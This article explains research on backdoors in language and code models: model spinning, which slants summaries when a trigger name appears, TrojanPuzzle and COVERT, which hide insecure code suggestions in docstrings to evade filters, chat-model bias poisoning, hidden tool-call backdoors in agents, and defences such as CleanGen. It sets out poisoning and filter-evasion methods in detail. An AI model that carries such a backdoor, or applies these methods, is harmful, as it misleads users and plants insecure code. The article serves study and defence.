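# Backdoors in language and code models at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy: model spinning and TrojanPuzzle

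## What a backdoor in a language model is and who could put one there

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone hides in the model during training and that appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as users expect, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The risk falls mainly on people who build on models or data made by others, since anyone who handled the model or data beforehand could have planted a backdoor.

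Two papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a computer-security conference held since 1980, demonstrated such attacks on models that write text and code. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), both at Cornell Tech, made models for summarization, translation and text generation slant their output whenever a chosen name appeared. They called the attack model spinning, and the symposium lists their paper in its *Accepted Papers* (2022). In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), a team of ten from Microsoft, the University of Virginia and the University of California, Santa Barbara, made code-suggestion models propose insecure code by planting text in the comments of training files. Their paper appeared in the symposium's proceedings in May 2024.

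### How developers build a language model

Building a language model usually takes two stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of unlabelled text and learns to predict parts of it. For models of the GPT type the part to predict is the next token, a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the sum

L = Σ log P(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ; θ),

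which grows as the model gives higher probability to the tokens that really come next. Other models, such as the summarizer BART, receive text with some tokens masked and learn to restore them. Either way the result is a pretrained model, with a broad command of language and no particular job.

The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller set of examples, usually to produce a task-specific model. For summarization, each example is an article paired with its summary.

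Few organisations can afford pretraining, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put at around 500,000 iterations over gigabytes or terabytes of data, with up to 8,000 examples in each batch. Fine-tuning costs less but still required several graphics processors at the batch sizes then standard. Many users therefore start from a pretrained or task-specific model they have downloaded.

The usual place to find a model is Hugging Face's Model Hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the main global platform for sharing models since 2019 and analyzes 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) counts 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January. It also counts a million datasets.

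Many of these models are adaptations of other models. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family. Models from unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and individuals and small groups mostly compress, adapt and redistribute other people's base models. A user who downloads such a derivative has to trust its uploader as well as the original developer, and sometimes a chain of people in between. The top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads, so a backdoor in one popular base model could reach many users.

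Code models follow the same two stages, and their developers collect most of the fine-tuning data from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. To build CodeGen, the family of models that Aghakhani and colleagues attacked, Salesforce first trained a model on The Pile, a general text collection in which 7.6% of the data is code from GitHub. It then fine-tuned that model on code in six programming languages, and fine-tuned the result again on Python files gathered from GitHub in October 2021. Nobody can read through a collection of that size, and each repository's owner decides what goes into it.

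### A simple backdoor, and why it is easy to recognise

Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker adds a few hundred reviews to the training set that all mention a studio with the invented name "Meridian" and are all labeled "positive", though many are scathing. Adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. The trained classifier associates the word with the label, so it calls any review that contains "Meridian" positive but still sorts other reviews correctly. The word is the trigger, and the output the attacker wants, here the label "positive", is the payload.

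The classifier has in effect learned two tasks. The main task maps ordinary inputs to correct outputs, and the backdoor task maps inputs containing the trigger to whatever the attacker chose. The attacker acts only before or during training, which distinguishes a backdoor from an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a model that has no backdoor. In both symposium papers, the attacker has no access to the inputs once the model is in use, so the trigger must be something that appears in them anyway, such as a politician's name in a news article or a programmer's call to a common library.

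The weakness of the Meridian backdoor is that anyone who sees the label "positive" on a review that calls a film unwatchable will notice the error. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe more generally that when an input has a single correct answer, a backdoored model cannot give an output that is both correct and different from what a clean model would have given. This limit applies to tasks such as sentiment classification and part-of-speech tagging.

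An article can have many acceptable summaries. Two editors summarizing a company's annual results might lead with the rise in sales or with the redundancies, and neither would be wrong. An attacker can exploit this latitude by pushing the model towards the acceptable summaries that serve the attacker's purpose. The payload is then a property of the output, such as positive sentiment, rather than a fixed label or phrase, because a positive summary of a court case has to differ from a positive summary of a product launch. A second model scores whether the output has that property. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this extra demand the meta-task. Formally, it is a function that returns 1 if an output meets the demand and 0 otherwise. A meta-backdoor is a backdoor that must satisfy the meta-task while the model still does its main task well.

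Code lies somewhere between the two. A programmer who encrypts data with the standard cipher AES has to choose a mode of operation, such as CBC or ECB. The program runs and decrypts the data correctly with either one. But ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks produce identical encrypted blocks, which reveal patterns in the original. A security specialist would call ECB a mistake, but a test of whether the program works would miss it, and a programmer in a hurry might too.

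Quality is also harder to measure when many answers are acceptable, and the experiments use two approximate scores. ROUGE measures how far a model's summary overlaps with a human-written one by counting shared single words (ROUGE-1), shared pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) or the longest matching sequence (ROUGE-L). Higher is better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It equals exp(−L/N), where L is the sum given above and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 26 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens. As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, ROUGE does not measure whether a summary is truthful or coherent, so a slanted summary can still score well.

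### Three ways into the pipeline

A supply-chain attack is an attack through data, code or models that the victim gets from someone else. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examine three points where an attacker could introduce spin.

The first is the training data. The victim fine-tunes a clean pretrained model on a dataset that contains the attacker's examples. To make these examples, the attacker adds the trigger to existing articles, has an already spun model summarize them, and keeps only the summaries that score well enough on both ROUGE and the meta-task.

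An attacker can also put the backdoor in a pretrained model. They take a clean model, continue its pretraining with the meta-task added, and offer the result for download. The victim then fine-tunes it for summarization on data the attacker has never seen, so the spin has to carry over to a task the attacker did not train for.

The third route is through the task-specific model. A victim might download a finished summarizer and fine-tune it a little further on clean in-house documents, and the spin has to survive that extra training. In the experiments, all three routes produced some spin, and poisoned data produced the most.

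An attacker could also tamper with the code that runs the training or the channels that store and deliver the model, and outsourcing the training creates another opening. Altered weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are especially hard to trace. In well-run software projects, each line of code has a named author and goes through review, which makes it risky for a rogue developer to slip in a backdoor. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, observe that weights usually have no such history, because they are trained continuously and version-control systems typically do not track how they changed.

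### The earlier attack on code completion

The other two papers both grew out of that one. Roei Schuster, Congzheng Song, Eran Tromer and Vitaly Shmatikov published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, and Shmatikov later wrote the spinning paper with Bagdasaryan. The 2021 paper deals with code completion, the editor feature that suggests how to continue a line, and its attack became the baseline for TrojanPuzzle.

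Schuster and colleagues chose three payloads that programmers were already prone to write by mistake. The first two were ECB mode and SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections, written in Python as `PROTOCOL_SSLv3`. The usual safe option at the time, `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, differs by only one character and, despite its name, excludes the old versions. The third was using too few iterations when deriving an encryption key from a password, which makes the password easier to guess.

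The attacker searches a large collection of code for lines in which programmers make the security choice in question, and these situations are the triggers. The attacker then inserts such a line, with the insecure option filled in, into each of a set of ordinary files and checks that the file still parses as valid Python. The code does not need to do anything sensible, because nobody will run it. The team made 800 such files for each payload. For ECB and SSLv3, they added a further 800 with harmless uses of the same library to keep the model's other suggestions accurate.

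They then trained two completion models on 2,800 popular repositories plus the poisoned files, one based on GPT-2 and the other on Pythia, an older design that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. In the GPT-2 model, the share of test files for which ECB was the first suggestion rose from 0% to 100%. The share rose from 2.2% to 90.5% for SSLv3 and from 0.6% to 77.4% for the low iteration count. The attack worked less well on Pythia. SSLv3 reached 39.5%, and ECB never became the first suggestion, though it appeared more often among the top five. The team created the test files by inserting security-relevant lines at random places in real code, so the figures measure what the models suggest once a programmer reaches such a line, but not how often that happens.

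The poisoning could not be detected from the GPT-2 model's overall accuracy. The correct completion was among its top five suggestions in 92.6–92.9% of cases after poisoning, compared with 92.7% before. When the team instead fine-tuned an already trained model directly on the poisoned files, which they call model poisoning, the effect was as strong or stronger, and accuracy fell to about 92%.

They also tried to confine the backdoor to a single victim by linking the payload to features of one repository, such as a recurring import or an author line. Direct fine-tuning did this well. Data poisoning, the method available to an attacker who can only contribute data, was less precise. The poisoned GPT-2 model ranked ECB first in 49.5% of files from the chosen repositories and also in 22.0% of files from others.

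The attack leaves the insecure line in plain code in every poisoned file, where static analysis, which automatically checks code for known flaws without running it, can find it. When Aghakhani and colleagues recreated the attack with a different payload, an insecure way of rendering web pages, an existing rule for the static-analysis tool Semgrep caught every poisoned file. Their own attacks move the poison into docstrings, explanatory text that Python does not execute, and TrojanPuzzle also leaves out part of the payload.

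### What each attacker controls

The two symposium papers assume attackers in quite different positions.

| | Model spinning | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker produces | A spun model, or training data made with one | Code files with poisoned docstrings |
| How it reaches the victim | The victim downloads the model or dataset | The victim collects public code that includes the files |
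| Control over training | Full control of the attacker's own model, none over the victim's later fine-tuning | None |
| Knowledge of the victim's model | The attacker supplies the model, except when passing on data alone | No need to know the architecture |
| Control over inputs once the model is in use | None | None |

Model spinning requires more skill, since the attacker has to run a modified training procedure, but it can be done with little computing power. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov started from public pretrained models, ran each experiment on a single graphics processor and aimed to finish each run within a day. Their attacker can also test the spun model before releasing it. Persuading anyone to use it may be harder, because downloads are heavily concentrated among a few well-known models.

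The TrojanPuzzle attacker needs only to publish files where developers gather training data. These developers often select repositories by their number of stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". Schuster and colleagues found that about 600 stars were enough to place a Python repository among the top 5,000, and that several online services sold stars. But the attacker can't control whether a developer includes the files, how much clean code surrounds them or how long the training runs. Success also depends on a programmer accepting the insecure suggestion. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the programmer will accept it with little checking, and cite an experiment by Perry and co-workers in which people with access to a code model wrote code with more security flaws than people who worked unaided.

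## Model spinning: slanting a model's output when a chosen name appears

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat the meta-task as a test t, with t(y) = 1 when an output y meets the attacker's demand. An ordinary backdoor fits the same definition with a trivial test, which checks whether the output equals a label or phrase the attacker chose beforehand. For positive spin, the attacker uses a sentiment classifier as the test.

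A meta-backdoor needs an output y that belongs to A(x), the set of acceptable outputs for an input x, and for which t(y) = 1. If a task has only one right answer, as with the "Meridian" film reviews, A(x) has one member and the attacker has no alternative. Even when a task has many right answers, there may be none with t(y) = 1 for a particular input. For example, an article about a fatal fire may have dozens of good summaries, none of them positive.

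### Pseudo-words

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted spin by changing the training procedure so that a sentiment classifier scores the summarizer's output as it learns. They did this because planting spin through the data alone would require articles that mention the name, each paired with a positive summary. Such pairs rarely exist, especially for a new politician or product. Writing them by hand is slow, and generating them automatically would take a model that writes positive summaries on demand, which is what the attacker is trying to build.

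The summarizer cannot be trained directly on the classifier's score. At each position, the summarizer assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,265 tokens for BART), and a separate procedure then picks one. The classifier reads only the picked tokens. Training relies on calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the error, and the picking step breaks that calculation. Suppose "disappointed" has a probability of 0.60 and a small adjustment lowers it to 0.59. The procedure still picks "disappointed" and the classifier returns the same score, which doesn't show that the adjustment helped.

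Pseudo-words avoid the picking step. The classifier represents each token w as a list of numbers e(w), called its embedding. Instead of the embedding of one chosen token, the classifier receives an average of all the embeddings, weighted by the summarizer's probabilities p(w):

pseudo-word = Σ p(w) · e(w)

If the summarizer assigns probability 0.6 to "disappointed", 0.3 to "cautious" and 0.1 to "hopeful", the classifier receives 0.6·e(disappointed) + 0.3·e(cautious) + 0.1·e(hopeful), a blend that matches no real word. Moving one percentage point from "disappointed" to "hopeful" slightly changes the blend and therefore the score. Training can trace that change back to the summarizer's parameters. The classifier's own parameters stay frozen, because otherwise training could achieve the attacker's goal by making the classifier call everything positive.

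This works best when both models split text into the same tokens. BART and the RoBERTa-based classifier have identical vocabularies, and GPT-2 shares 49,407 of its 50,257 tokens with RoBERTa. The German-English translation model shares only 23,283 of its 58,101 tokens, so some of the content doesn't reach the classifier.

The attacker also needs training articles that contain the trigger, which was the word "Bolshevik" in most of the experiments. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made them by copying existing articles and their summaries. When they replaced a random word in the article with the trigger, the model learned never to use the trigger in a summary, probably because the training summaries didn't contain it. They had more success when they chose a name that appeared in both the article and its summary and replaced every occurrence with the trigger. The copied summaries were not especially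 positive, so the slant came entirely from the classifier.

### The four-part loss

A loss is a measure of error that training tries to lower. The loss for a spun model combines four parts:

loss = α·L₁ + (1 − α)·L₂ + (1/c)·[α·L₃ + (1 − α)·L₄]

The number α divides the weight between the main task and the meta-task, and c scales down the last two parts. For GPT-2, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov set α to 0.9 and c to 4, which gives L₃ a weight of 0.9/4 = 0.225 and L₄ a weight of 0.1/4 = 0.025.

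| Part | Input | Output that lowers the loss | Weight | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | Without the trigger | Close to the reference text | 0.9 | The model's ordinary quality |
| L₂ | With the trigger | Positive | 0.1 | The spin |
| L₃ | With the trigger | Close to the reference text | 0.225 | The quality of the slanted output |
| L₄ | Without the trigger | Negative | 0.025 | The backdoor's secrecy, by keeping spin out of other outputs |

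For BART, c was also 4, but an algorithm chose α automatically during training.

The last two parts have small weights, but the attack fails without them. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed both, the classifier scored 99.5% of BART's outputs on articles with the trigger as positive, but ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 1.8 because the model had stopped summarizing.

Giving these losses too much weight also distorts the output, because L₄ rewards negative output rather than normal output. With c at 1, only 21.7% of BART's summaries of articles without the trigger were positive, compared with 41.2% for the clean model. With c at 4, the figure was 40.3%.

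### What the spun models wrote

The main experiment used XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. With the trigger present, 65.3% of the spun model's summaries were positive, compared with 41.2% of the clean model's, while ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 for the clean model to 40.2 for the spun one.

Some of the slanted outputs are easier to notice than others. One article reports that a lion has escaped from a South African park and mentions that a lion killed a tourist at another park the week before. The model with positive spin wrote about "a badass lion". A reader would have no reason to suspect the summary from the model with negative spin, which described the escape plainly and added the earlier attack that the clean model had left out.

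Other outputs were false. A model spun to suggest success produced a summary of an article about the Scottish town of Livingston in which the town played a part in a Labour election victory that the article does not report. That summary scored 37.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 32.1 for the clean model's.

The same method worked on other tasks and datasets, but the results varied widely. The table gives the share of outputs with the sentiment the attacker wanted. Quality means ROUGE-1 for summaries, perplexity (lower is better) for GPT-2, and BLEU (which counts short word sequences shared with a human translation) for translations.

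| Model and data | Quality, clean → spun with trigger | Clean model | Spun, no trigger | Spun, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 41.7 → 40.2 | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| Larger BART, XSum | 45.1 → 42.9 | 41.2% | 41.6% | 61.0% |
| BART, SAMSum (chat dialogues) | 48.0 → 46.5 | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 42.2 → 40.8 | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% |
| BART, Newsroom (38 news publishers) | 38.6 → 35.0 | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% |
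| BART, BIGPATENT (US patents) | 40.1 → 39.9 | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-2, text generation | 26.3 → 29.4 | 48.3% | 34.8% | 94.4% |
| German to English | 39.4 → 32.1 | 31.2% | 31.5% | 53.6% |
| Russian to English | 29.7 → 25.2 | 34.5% | 34.5% | 48.1% |

GPT-2 shows the largest gain, probably because it continues a text freely and doesn't have to match the content of an article. Its output also reads the worst. One sample uses "fantastic" three times in four sentences, once right after the South African president calls a killing "horrific". The same classifier guided the training and scored these outputs, so a high score partly reflects how well the model learned to produce text that this classifier scores highly, and a human judge might have given lower scores.

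Translation lost the most quality, with BLEU falling by 7.3 points for German. The test sentences were short, so changing one word could alter the meaning. Also, replacing a name in both input and output does not work when the two are in different languages.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expected newer and bigger models to give even better results. In their test, the larger BART, with 406 million parameters instead of 140 million, produced better summaries but showed a smaller spin effect. Its share of positive summaries rose by 19.8 points, compared with 24.1 for the smaller model.

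They also tried 15 different triggers on XSum, and the gain ranged from 8.4 points for "David Attenborough" to 29.5 for "Mozilla". How common a name was in the data did not predict the gain. "Twitter" gained 28.3 points and "United Nations" 9.7, though both are common. The invented name "Marsha Mellow" gained 27.9, so an attacker can target a person or product that nobody has written about yet. Stronger spin generally lowered quality more. Triggers that gained around 10 points lowered ROUGE-1 by one point or less, and those that gained around 28 lowered it by 2.0 to 2.4.

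### Where the spin fails or becomes visible

The attack barely worked on Newsroom, and it made the model's summaries worse. Positive summaries rose by about 2.5 points, while ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7.

Even on XSum, roughly a third of the summaries did not turn positive when the trigger appeared. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say this is because the effect depends on where the trigger appears in the article, which the attacker cannot control, and because some articles are so negative that no coherent summary of them is positive. Training for 300,000 steps instead of 200,000 brought ROUGE-1 with the trigger back up to 41.8, but the share of positive summaries dropped to 49%.

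Spinning changes the patent summarizer's output even on inputs without the trigger. Its share of positive summaries on these inputs fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, and GPT-2's fell from 48.3% to 34.8%. The likely cause is L₄, which pushes ordinary outputs towards the negative. A tester who compared the sentiment of the patent summaries with those of a clean model would notice the difference without knowing the trigger. A tester who checked only ROUGE would probably miss it, since ROUGE-1 on those inputs fell by just 0.7. On XSum, the change in sentiment was only 0.9 points, which would be hard to notice.

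### Whether slanted text changes minds

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not show the outputs to readers and left measuring persuasion to future user studies. Later experiments suggest that openly slanted AI text can influence readers, though none used a backdoored model.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed health topics. Summaries that stressed benefits or harms shifted attitudes in the same direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested summaries of product reviews on 278 people and found that negative summaries shifted opinions more than positive ones. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

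Conversation may be more persuasive. In an experiment reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a chat model instructed to argue one side of an issue moved voters' attitudes by over 10 percentage points more than a model without that instruction. A spun summary is less persuasive than any of these because it has to stay close to its source and is slanted only some of the time.

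### Biased chat models

Attackers who target chat models no longer need pseudo-words to make up for a shortage of training examples, because a capable chat model can write slanted answers for them. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used an OpenAI model to write such answers and substituted them for 520 of the 52,000 examples used to fine-tune Alpaca, an early open chat model. The trigger was a topic rather than a word. Negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%, and negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%. Positive answers on these two topics could increase less, because the clean model already gave them more than 80% of the time. On abortion, positive answers rose from 35.5% to 73%.

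Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, reused these three topics but assumed a stronger attacker, who builds the model and can therefore poison any or all of the training data. They ran over 1,000 evaluations, mostly on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. Two of their five attack methods used particular words as triggers and three used topics. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer, and they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13.

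Negative bias was much easier to plant. Depending on the method, the negative backdoors averaged between 0.17 and 0.48, while the best positive one reached only 0.10, barely below the clean model. Yan and colleagues' method worked best. In a variant where the slanted answer follows a normal one, it scored 0.52 or 0.53 on all three topics with just 5% of the data poisoned, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 0.46. Another method reached the highest score, 0.61 on Joe Biden, but that model's MMLU score dropped to 0.21, below random guessing among four options.

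Das and colleagues suggest that positive answers are harder to learn than negative ones. For all three topics, the clean model's perplexity was higher on the positive training answers. For Joe Biden, it was 7.24 on the positive answers and 5.39 on the negative ones. The researchers did not test whether more predictable positive answers would close the gap.

The scale may also explain part of the result. It measures negativity, so neutral and glowing answers can both score close to 0, and a model that starts at 0.13 has little room to show an improvement. On abortion, the method that had doubled the share of positive answers in Alpaca lowered the Llama 2 score only from 0.13 to 0.11 or 0.12, though the difference between the models may matter too. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model named a chosen person, country or religion as its favourite,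 and they succeeded in planting positive attachments in GPT-4.1 and several smaller models.

In the 2022 experiments, positive spin produced the larger gain, 24.1 points against 14.8 for negative spin. But 58.8% of the clean BART summaries were already negative, so negative spin had fewer summaries left to change. As a share of the summaries each could change, the gains were similar. Positive spin converted a net 41% of the summaries that were not already positive, and negative spin converted a net 36% of those that were not already negative. The 2022 and 2026 numbers are not directly comparable because the models and measures differ, but in both cases pushing a model further in the direction it already leaned had less visible effect.

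### Two defences and what they cost

Das and colleagues also tested two ways of removing the bias from a model without knowing the trigger. The first, CROW, fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly between layers, on the theory that backdoors cause irregular jumps. It removed most of the negative bias planted by some methods, but not by the strongest, Yan and colleagues' method, whose two variants averaged 0.37 and 0.48 before CROW and 0.39 and 0.44 after it. CROW also made the models less capable. Average MMLU scores fell from the clean model's 0.46 to between 0.23 and 0.41, depending on the attack. Some models with a positive backdoor became more negative than the clean model.

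CleanGen, the second defence, leaves the suspect model unchanged and runs a trusted model beside it. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with the trusted model's choice. This brought average negativity back to 0.13 or 0.14 for every attack. MMLU scores stayed between 0.44 and 0.48. (The printed averages of about 0.24 for two of the attacks contradict the individual results in the same table and appear to be mistakes.)

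This defence takes more computation, since both models have to be in memory at once. The test also favoured the defence, because the trusted model was the clean original of the model under attack. A defender who has that original could use it instead, unless the suspect version offers something the original lacks.

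## TrojanPuzzle: teaching a code model insecure suggestions through docstrings

Developers who fine-tune a code model on public files can try to filter out poisoned files before training. Aghakhani and colleagues designed two attacks, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, to evade such filters. For comparison, they also ran SIMPLE, their version of the 2021 attack by Schuster's team. The three attacks leave different evidence in the training files.

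The SIMPLE attack takes real files that contain secure code and replaces that code with an insecure version, which static analysis can detect.

COVERT puts the same code in a docstring. Static-analysis tools generally skip docstrings, but the model trains on every token in the file. COVERT includes the whole poisoned file in the docstring because a model trained with only the insecure line there would learn to suggest it only in docstrings. A defender who knows what to search for can still find the payload with a plain text search of the entire file.

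TrojanPuzzle also uses docstrings, but one part of the payload never appears in any poisoned file, so a search for the complete payload finds nothing.

### How the model fills in the missing word

Suppose a library has a function called `paint_room`, and an attacker wants the model to suggest `quickpaint` to anyone who uses it. A defender might search for `quickpaint`, so the attacker keeps it out of the training files. One file has `apple_room` near the top and `quickapple` further down. Another has `river_room` and `quickriver`. The word before `_room` changes from file to file, but the second name always ends with it, so the model learns to copy that word. When a programmer's own file contains `paint_room`, the model copies "paint" and suggests `quickpaint`.

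Language models of this type are good at such copying because their attention layers, which weigh earlier tokens by relevance, let them reuse a word from much further up. But the missing word must already be in the developer's file above the point where the suggestion begins, so the attacker has to choose a word that usually appears in that coding situation, for example in the line that imports the library.

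Aghakhani and colleagues counted how often this happened in real code for the four weaknesses they tested. A relevant file is one that contains the coding situation in question.

| Weakness | What an outsider could do | Relevant files | Files that contained the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Make a web page run their code | 1,345 | 1,319 (98%) |
| Path traversal | Obtain files from outside the permitted folder | 88 | 77 (88%) |
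| Unsafe deserialization | Hide commands in a data file that the program loads | 862 | 792 (92%) |
| SQL injection | Change what a database query does | 249 | 93 (37%) |

For SQL injection the missing part was a pair of quotation marks, and nearly two-thirds of the relevant files had none to copy.

### How the researchers tested the attacks

The January 2024 version of the paper uses 614,901 Python files from 18,310 GitHub repositories. The researchers divided the files by repository, so that the clean training files came from different projects than the poisoned files and test prompts. For each weakness, they chose ten relevant files and made 16 poisoned copies of each. These 160 copies made up 0.2% of a fine-tuning set of 80,000 files, and the rest were clean.

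They then fine-tuned CodeGen models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters for up to three epochs, or passes through the data. They tested each model on 40 relevant files it had not seen, cutting each file off just before the safe line and having the model continue. They generated 50 suggestions per prompt at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls the randomness of token choice, and reported the highest of the three success rates. Only the exact payload counted as a success, not other insecure code.

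The measure, attack@k, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the first k suggestions contains the payload. If attack@10 is 20%, a programmer who takes the first suggestion probably has less than a 20% chance of getting insecure code. Choosing the best temperature also favours the attacker, who doesn't control that setting in practice.

### How often the payload appeared

The table gives averages over the four weaknesses and, except in the two rows for the third epoch, over all three epochs.

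| Test | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M model, attack@10 | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| 350M model, attack@50 | 56.88% | 54.58% | 38.54% |
| 350M model, attack@10, third epoch only | 36.88% | 36.25% | 16.88% |
| 350M model, attack@10, twice as many training files | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.0% |
| 2.7B model, attack@10 | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |
| 2.7B model, attack@10, third epoch only | 28.75% | 28.13% | 15.0% |

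Some of these suggestions would have appeared without any attack. Before fine-tuning, the 350M model produced the path-traversal flaw within ten suggestions for 12.5% of prompts and the SQL flaw for 2.5%. It never produced the other two. Across the four flaws, the average rate was 3.75% at ten suggestions and about 5.6% at 50. TrojanPuzzle raised the ten-suggestion rate to more than five times this baseline, and COVERT raised it to eleven times.

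Hiding the payload in docstrings barely reduced the attack's success rate. With ten suggestions, SIMPLE and COVERT differed by one prompt out of 160. Leaving out part of the payload roughly halved the success rate.

Cross-site scripting was the hardest weakness for all three attacks to induce. The researchers found its payload only seven times in the 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 for path traversal and 87 for deserialization, where the attacks worked best. They suspect that it is harder to make a model suggest code that was rare in its training data. If so, developers are most exposed in areas where programmers already make the mistake.

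More training did not strengthen the backdoor. TrojanPuzzle's attack@10 on the small model was 18.13% after one epoch and 16.88% after three, and the published average implies about 26% after two. When the researchers extended the path-traversal test to ten epochs, the rate fell from 52.5% after the second epoch to 17.5%. This surprised them because earlier work on image classifiers found that models fit poisoned data more closely with more training. Longer training is still a poor defence, because COVERT's rate was 50% after ten epochs.

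The larger model was slightly less vulnerable on average, but after one epoch TrojanPuzzle succeeded more often against it (26.88%) than against the smaller one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The researchers also used one developer's author line as the trigger for the path-traversal backdoor. After one epoch, the three attacks averaged an 80.83% success rate at 50 suggestions on prompts with that line. By the third epoch, TrojanPuzzle had dropped to 45%, while SIMPLE was still at 75%. Every prompt in this test contained the line, so the test did not measure how often other developers would get the payload.

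### What ordinary tests of the model showed

The poison had little visible effect on scores for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. After three epochs, the small model fine-tuned on clean data solved 17.68% of the problems at least once in 50 attempts, and the small poisoned models averaged 14.63%, a difference of five problems. After one epoch, the poisoned models had been slightly ahead, with 14.22% against 13.19%. Among the larger models, the poisoned ones were ahead after three epochs, with 34.3–34.8% against 31.71% for the clean one.

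Perplexity was no more useful for telling the small poisoned models from the clean one. On 10,000 unrelated Python files, it stayed between 4.15 and 4.80 for the poisoned models and between 4.21 and 4.63 for the clean one.

### Why more clean data doesn't dilute the poison

Doubling the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files, with the same 160 poisoned ones, halved the share of poison to 0.1%. TrojanPuzzle's attack@10 hardly changed, while the other two attacks' rates fell by about six points. In the path-traversal test, the researchers increased the set to 240,000 files, and TrojanPuzzle's best rate was 55%, the same as with 80,000. They attribute this to the ability of large language models to memorize rare examples. Adding clean code to a suspect corpus therefore gives a developer little protection, because the model still trains on the same number of poisoned files in each epoch.

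*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found the same pattern in pretraining, in a much larger study. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added poisoned documents to the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents it failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

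Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again determined how well the attack worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

These results support the finding about code models, but they do not show that 250 files are enough to make a model suggest insecure code. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoors in code, which earlier research had found harder to plant. The study also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Aghakhani and colleagues did not vary the number of poisoned files to find the smallest number that works.

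Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant hidden tool calls, in which an AI agent uses a program without the user's knowledge. No run produced a backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, but backdoors became common from about 1,000.

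In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 100 million tokens. The 250 documents in the 2025 study contained roughly 420,000. After clean further training, their 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. So a small number of documents can be enough for a simple backdoor, but there is no single number below which a corpus is safe.

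### What each filter removes

| Filter | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis of the code | Finds the payload if a rule covers it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Text search of the whole file for a known payload | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it unless the search allows for the gap |
| Removing exact duplicates | Would leave 10 of the 160 files | Would leave 10 of the 160 files | Would leave most or all of them |
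| Removing near-duplicates | Would leave about 10 files | Would leave about 10 files | Would leave about 10 files |
| Deleting comments and docstrings | No effect | Removes the payload | Removes the payload |

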